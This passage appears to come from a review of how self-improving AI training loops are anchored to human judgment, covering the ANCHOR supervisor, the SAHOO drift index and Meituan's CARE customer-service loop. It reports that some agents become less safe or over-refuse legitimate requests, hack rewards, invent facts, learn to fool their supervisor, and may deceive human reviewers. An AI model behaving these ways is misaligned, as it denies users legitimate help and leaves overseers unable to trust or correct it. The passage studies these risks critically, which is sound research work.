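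*ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 finding that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its safety training. It also cites a 2026 study in which experience from harmless tasks alone made self-improving agents less safe. Adding examples of refusals reduced that decline, but the agents then refused too many legitimate requests.

ANCHOR is a language-model supervisor that monitors a self-play loop and comments on it. In the main experiments it was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and people contributed the written rules that it applies. At each training step, it can review the proposed task, the plan, the reasoning, the final output and the result of checking that output. It points out errors and risks but doesn't provide solutions. A language model then merges a summary of the comments into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model in training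 reads at the next step.

Shi and colleagues added ANCHOR to R-Zero and to Absolute Zero, the self-play system with a Python interpreter. As a control, they gave the trained model a fixed set of safety rules in its prompt but no comments. The first measure is the average success rate of harmful requests on three safety benchmarks, where lower is better.

| Loop and model | Before training | Loop alone | Fixed rules | ANCHOR |
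|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero, 4B | 20.1% | 16.0% | 14.1% | 10.0% |
| R-Zero, 8B | 19.2% | 12.8% | 11.2% | 7.9% |
| Absolute Zero, 3B coder | 15.6% | 24.1% | 23.5% | 22.5% |
| Absolute Zero, 7B | 20.9% | 19.7% | 19.6% | 19.1% |
| Absolute Zero, 7B coder | 18.2% | 21.1% | 19.7% | 16.2% |
| Absolute Zero, 14B coder | 13.7% | 15.6% | 15.0% | 13.9% |

Self-play without any supervisor lowered the success rate of harmful requests in both R-Zero models but raised it in three of the four Absolute Zero models. ANCHOR had the lowest rate of the three trained versions in every comparison, but for the 3B model it recovered only 1.6 of the 8.5 points lost in training.

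The second measure is resistance to reward hacking, scored on a benchmark from Shao and colleagues. The benchmark tests whether an agent's memory of past rewards leads it to pursue the reward instead of doing its task. Higher scores are better.

| Loop and model | Before training | Loop alone | Fixed rules | ANCHOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero, 4B | 56.1% | 29.3% | 39.0% | 53.7% |
| R-Zero, 8B | 61.0% | 34.1% | 43.9% | 73.2% |
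| Absolute Zero, 3B coder | 53.7% | 58.5% | 56.1% | 58.5% |
| Absolute Zero, 7B | 56.1% | 36.6% | 41.5% | 46.3% |
| Absolute Zero, 7B coder | 58.5% | 53.7% | 58.5% | 61.0% |
| Absolute Zero, 14B coder | 73.2% | 65.9% | 68.3% | 70.7% |

Every score in this table is a multiple of 1/41, so the test probably has 41 cases. If so, ANCHOR beat the fixed rules by 12 cases for the larger R-Zero model and 6 for the smaller one. For the Absolute Zero models, it beat them by only one or two cases, which could easily be chance.

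The control also gives the model less detailed rules than the supervisor has. Its fixed rules tell the model not to manipulate its reward signal, while the supervisor's rules explain this failure further and give unnecessary freebies for customers as an example. Part of ANCHOR's advantage may therefore come from passing on more specific rules rather than from watching the training. Giving the trained model the supervisor's full list from the start would test this.

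ANCHOR beat the fixed rules in 25 of 30 comparisons across all five measures, which also cover coding, mathematics and the severity of harmful answers. The five losses were all in coding or mathematics, and the largest was 2.0 points.

Shi and colleagues then removed the supervisor's comments on one part of the step at a time. Removing feedback on the checking results lowered the five measures the most, by an average of 14.3%. Removing comments on the reasoning lowered them by 6.2%, and removing comments on the final output lowered them by only 1.7%. The feedback on checking results is mostly a summary of how many answers passed, so the most useful part of ANCHOR depends least on the supervisor's own judgment.

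The gain per additional review peaked when the supervisor reviewed 30% to 40% of the material, and reviewing more than 80% brought little further benefit. Larger supervisors produced modest improvements in 18 of 20 comparisons. ANCHOR changed the average time per training step by between −1% and +16%.

The supervisor's weights don't change, so the loop can't train it to be more lenient. But it belongs to the same model family as the models it supervises, so it may share some of their errors, and the trained models could learn to produce work that looks acceptable to it.

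### Measuring distance from the original behaviour

ANCHOR comments on individual steps, whereas drift can also build up from steps that each look acceptable. Sahoo and colleagues designed SAHOO to catch this by comparing each new answer with the original model's answer, not with the previous round's. Their Goal Drift Index combines four measures:

- Semantic drift is (1 − c)/2, where c is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two answers.
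- Distributional drift is the distance between the embeddings of recent answers and those of the original ones, taken as groups.
- Structural drift is the average relative change in features such as length, number of lines and use of code blocks, with each change capped at 1.
- Lexical drift measures how much the frequencies of words have changed.

The weights are 0.38, 0.29, 0.21 and 0.12, in that order, and the process stops if the index passes 0.44. Sahoo and colleagues set these values using human labels of drift on 54 observations (18 tasks with three cycles each). The process also stops if quality barely changes for three cycles, if an answer fails all its explicit constraints, if the estimated risk of losing earlier gains is too high, or after 20 cycles.

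The index measures change, which isn't the same as misalignment. An answer that doubles in length and in every other structural feature adds 0.21 to the index, nearly half the threshold, even if the extra material is useful. Inserting "not" can reverse an answer's meaning while hardly affecting the index. An answer with an unrelated embedding and no words in common with the original would add only 0.19 + 0.12 = 0.31 from the semantic and lexical measures, so the process would stop only if the other two measures added enough.

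In the experiments, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model worked on 189 tasks, guided in each cycle by a prompt based on its earlier results. Average quality rose by 18.3% in coding, 16.8% in mathematics and 3.8% in truthfulness, and average drift was between 0.32 and 0.35. The model broke constraints 170 times in the truthfulness tasks, mostly by inventing facts, and never in coding or mathematics.

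These results don't show that SAHOO reduced drift, because Sahoo and colleagues ran no comparison without its safeguards. They say only that a system without them would probably drift more. Their account of when the process stopped is also inconsistent. They report in one place that 27.5% of tasks converged and in another that 91.5% did. They also report that the 16 remaining tasks passed a threshold after 4.5 cycles on average, which was supposed to end the run, but that the same tasks ran to the 20-cycle limit.

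### Rules, ratings and approval in a working system

A loop in commercial use shows how several human anchors can work together. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a 31-billion-parameter customer-service model at the food-delivery company Meituan, which the company developed to replace GPT-5.4. Each round goes as follows:

1. The current model serves some of the customers while GPT-5.4 serves the rest.
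2. An outside language model inspects the current model's conversations against the company's written procedures and finds the first wrong decision in each failure.
3. The outside model writes a correction, which goes through a separate check. If the fault lies in a tool or a written procedure, engineers or the procedure's owners fix that instead.
4. The model learns from a frozen copy of itself that has seen the diagnosis and the correction.
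5. The candidate takes a simulated test of 559 cases built from the current procedures. Its combined score for completing cases and avoiding errors must at least equal that of the version in use.
6. The candidate serves real customers alongside GPT-5.4, and a person decides whether to approve it.

The table's last column gives the difference between the company's model and GPT-5.4 in the share of four- and five-star ratings over the same period.

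| Version | Combined test score | Satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 93.29 | −4.6 points |
| Round 1 | 94.39 | −8.0 points |
| Round 2 | 94.93 | −4.9 points |
| Round 3 | 95.42 | −3.1 points |
| Round 4 | 95.53 | +0.3 points |
| Round 5 | 96.07 | +1.7 points |

The test score rose in every round, but after the first round the model fell further behind in customer satisfaction. This may be due to chance, because few customers left ratings. The initial gap of 4.6 points had a p-value of 0.03, which implies a standard error of about 2 points. If the next period had a similar number of ratings, a change of 3.4 points would not be unusual. The small leads in the last two rounds weren't statistically significant. The ratings suggest that the model roughly matched GPT-5.4 by the end, but they can't confirm that each round improved it.

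Jiang and colleagues use customer ratings to check the model but deliberately don't train on them. Most customers never leave a rating, and those who do leave it only at the end of a conversation. A rating may also reflect a late courier or bad food. Human judgments can be a useful independent check even when they are too sparse and noisy to be a good reward.

The results can't isolate the effect of human approval. Every round produced a version that went on to serve customers, so there was no rejected version to show what approval prevented.

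### Objections to human anchors

A few people may not represent everyone whose judgment matters, and collecting more judgments from the same people doesn't solve this. Suppose people differ in how often they approve of a system's answers, with an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 20 points. If ten people each judge 100 answers, the standard error of the average is about 6.5 points. With the same number of judgments spread across 100 people, it is about 2.5 points. A fixed panel also makes the same error in every round, so its preferences act as a bias. Drawing a new random panel each round turns much of that error into noise. Larger and changing panels help when developers can recruit from the right population, but not when recruitment leaves people out.

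Training directly on a small set of corrections can also damage a model. Jiang and colleagues compared three ways of learning from the same 280 model-written corrections. Imitating the text of the corrections made the model emit tool calls without stopping. Training it to prefer each correction to the original mistake made it transfer customers to human staff immediately, and it passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases. Learning from the frozen copy kept the pass rate at 94.1%, probably because the copy's answers differ from the model's own mainly where the correction matters, so training on them changes little else.

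Human judgments are also inconsistent. If the mistakes are random, they should weaken the training signal without redirecting it, like the random flips that Wilson and colleagues tested. Developers can estimate the error rate by giving the same items to two people and measuring how often they agree. If each person is independently wrong 20% of the time on yes-or-no questions, they will agree on 68% of items. As with models, though, high agreement doesn't prove that people are right. Sahoo and colleagues based their drift threshold on human labels without reporting how often the labellers agreed.

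Anchors can preserve old errors. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model is misaligned, their index measures distance from the wrong behaviour, and a real correction would count as drift. People can address this by revising the anchor, which is easiest with written rules. In CARE, the model reads the company's current procedures as part of its input, so a new procedure can take effect without retraining. Its training data mix failures from different periods, each judged by the procedure in force at the time, to teach the model to follow whatever procedure it receives. Jiang and colleagues haven't yet measured how well this works when a procedure changes after training. A revised anchor may also build in errors that the system has already introduced, which is the same risk as moving a reference model.

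This is more likely if the system's output influences the people who revise the anchor. Reviewers who read thousands of confident, fluent answers may come to accept that style as the standard. Sahoo and colleagues mention drift among evaluators as a risk, but none of the experiments above measures it, and there is no established remedy. Hiding which model produced an answer, as CARE does for its automatic inspectors, removes one source of influence, but the answers themselves can still affect reviewers. Developers could also ask reviewers to periodically regrade a fixed set of old answers. If the grades changed, the reviewers' standard would have moved, although the change might be an improvement. Neither measure would help much against a system able to deceive its reviewers. Sahoo and colleagues accept that human oversight may stop working for such systems and offer no solution within their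 framework.

Human supervision is also slow and expensive. R-Few reduces the human work by reusing questions already on the web, and ANCHOR does so by using a language model as the reviewer. ANCHOR's results suggest that reviewing a third of the material may be enough, but nobody has shown this for human reviewers. Infrequent reviews can miss the start of a problem. Sahoo and colleagues recommend that people look at the logs every 10 to 20 cycles, but in their experiments unstable tasks passed a threshold after 4.5 cycles on average. The automatic rules would therefore have to catch most problems first.

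Approving whole versions takes far fewer decisions than grading individual answers. CARE's five updates took about ten weeks, so people had to approve roughly one every two weeks. If a loop produced a candidate every hour, they would have to approve more than 300 in two weeks. People would have to approve updates in batches, and errors could accumulate within each batch before anyone checked it.
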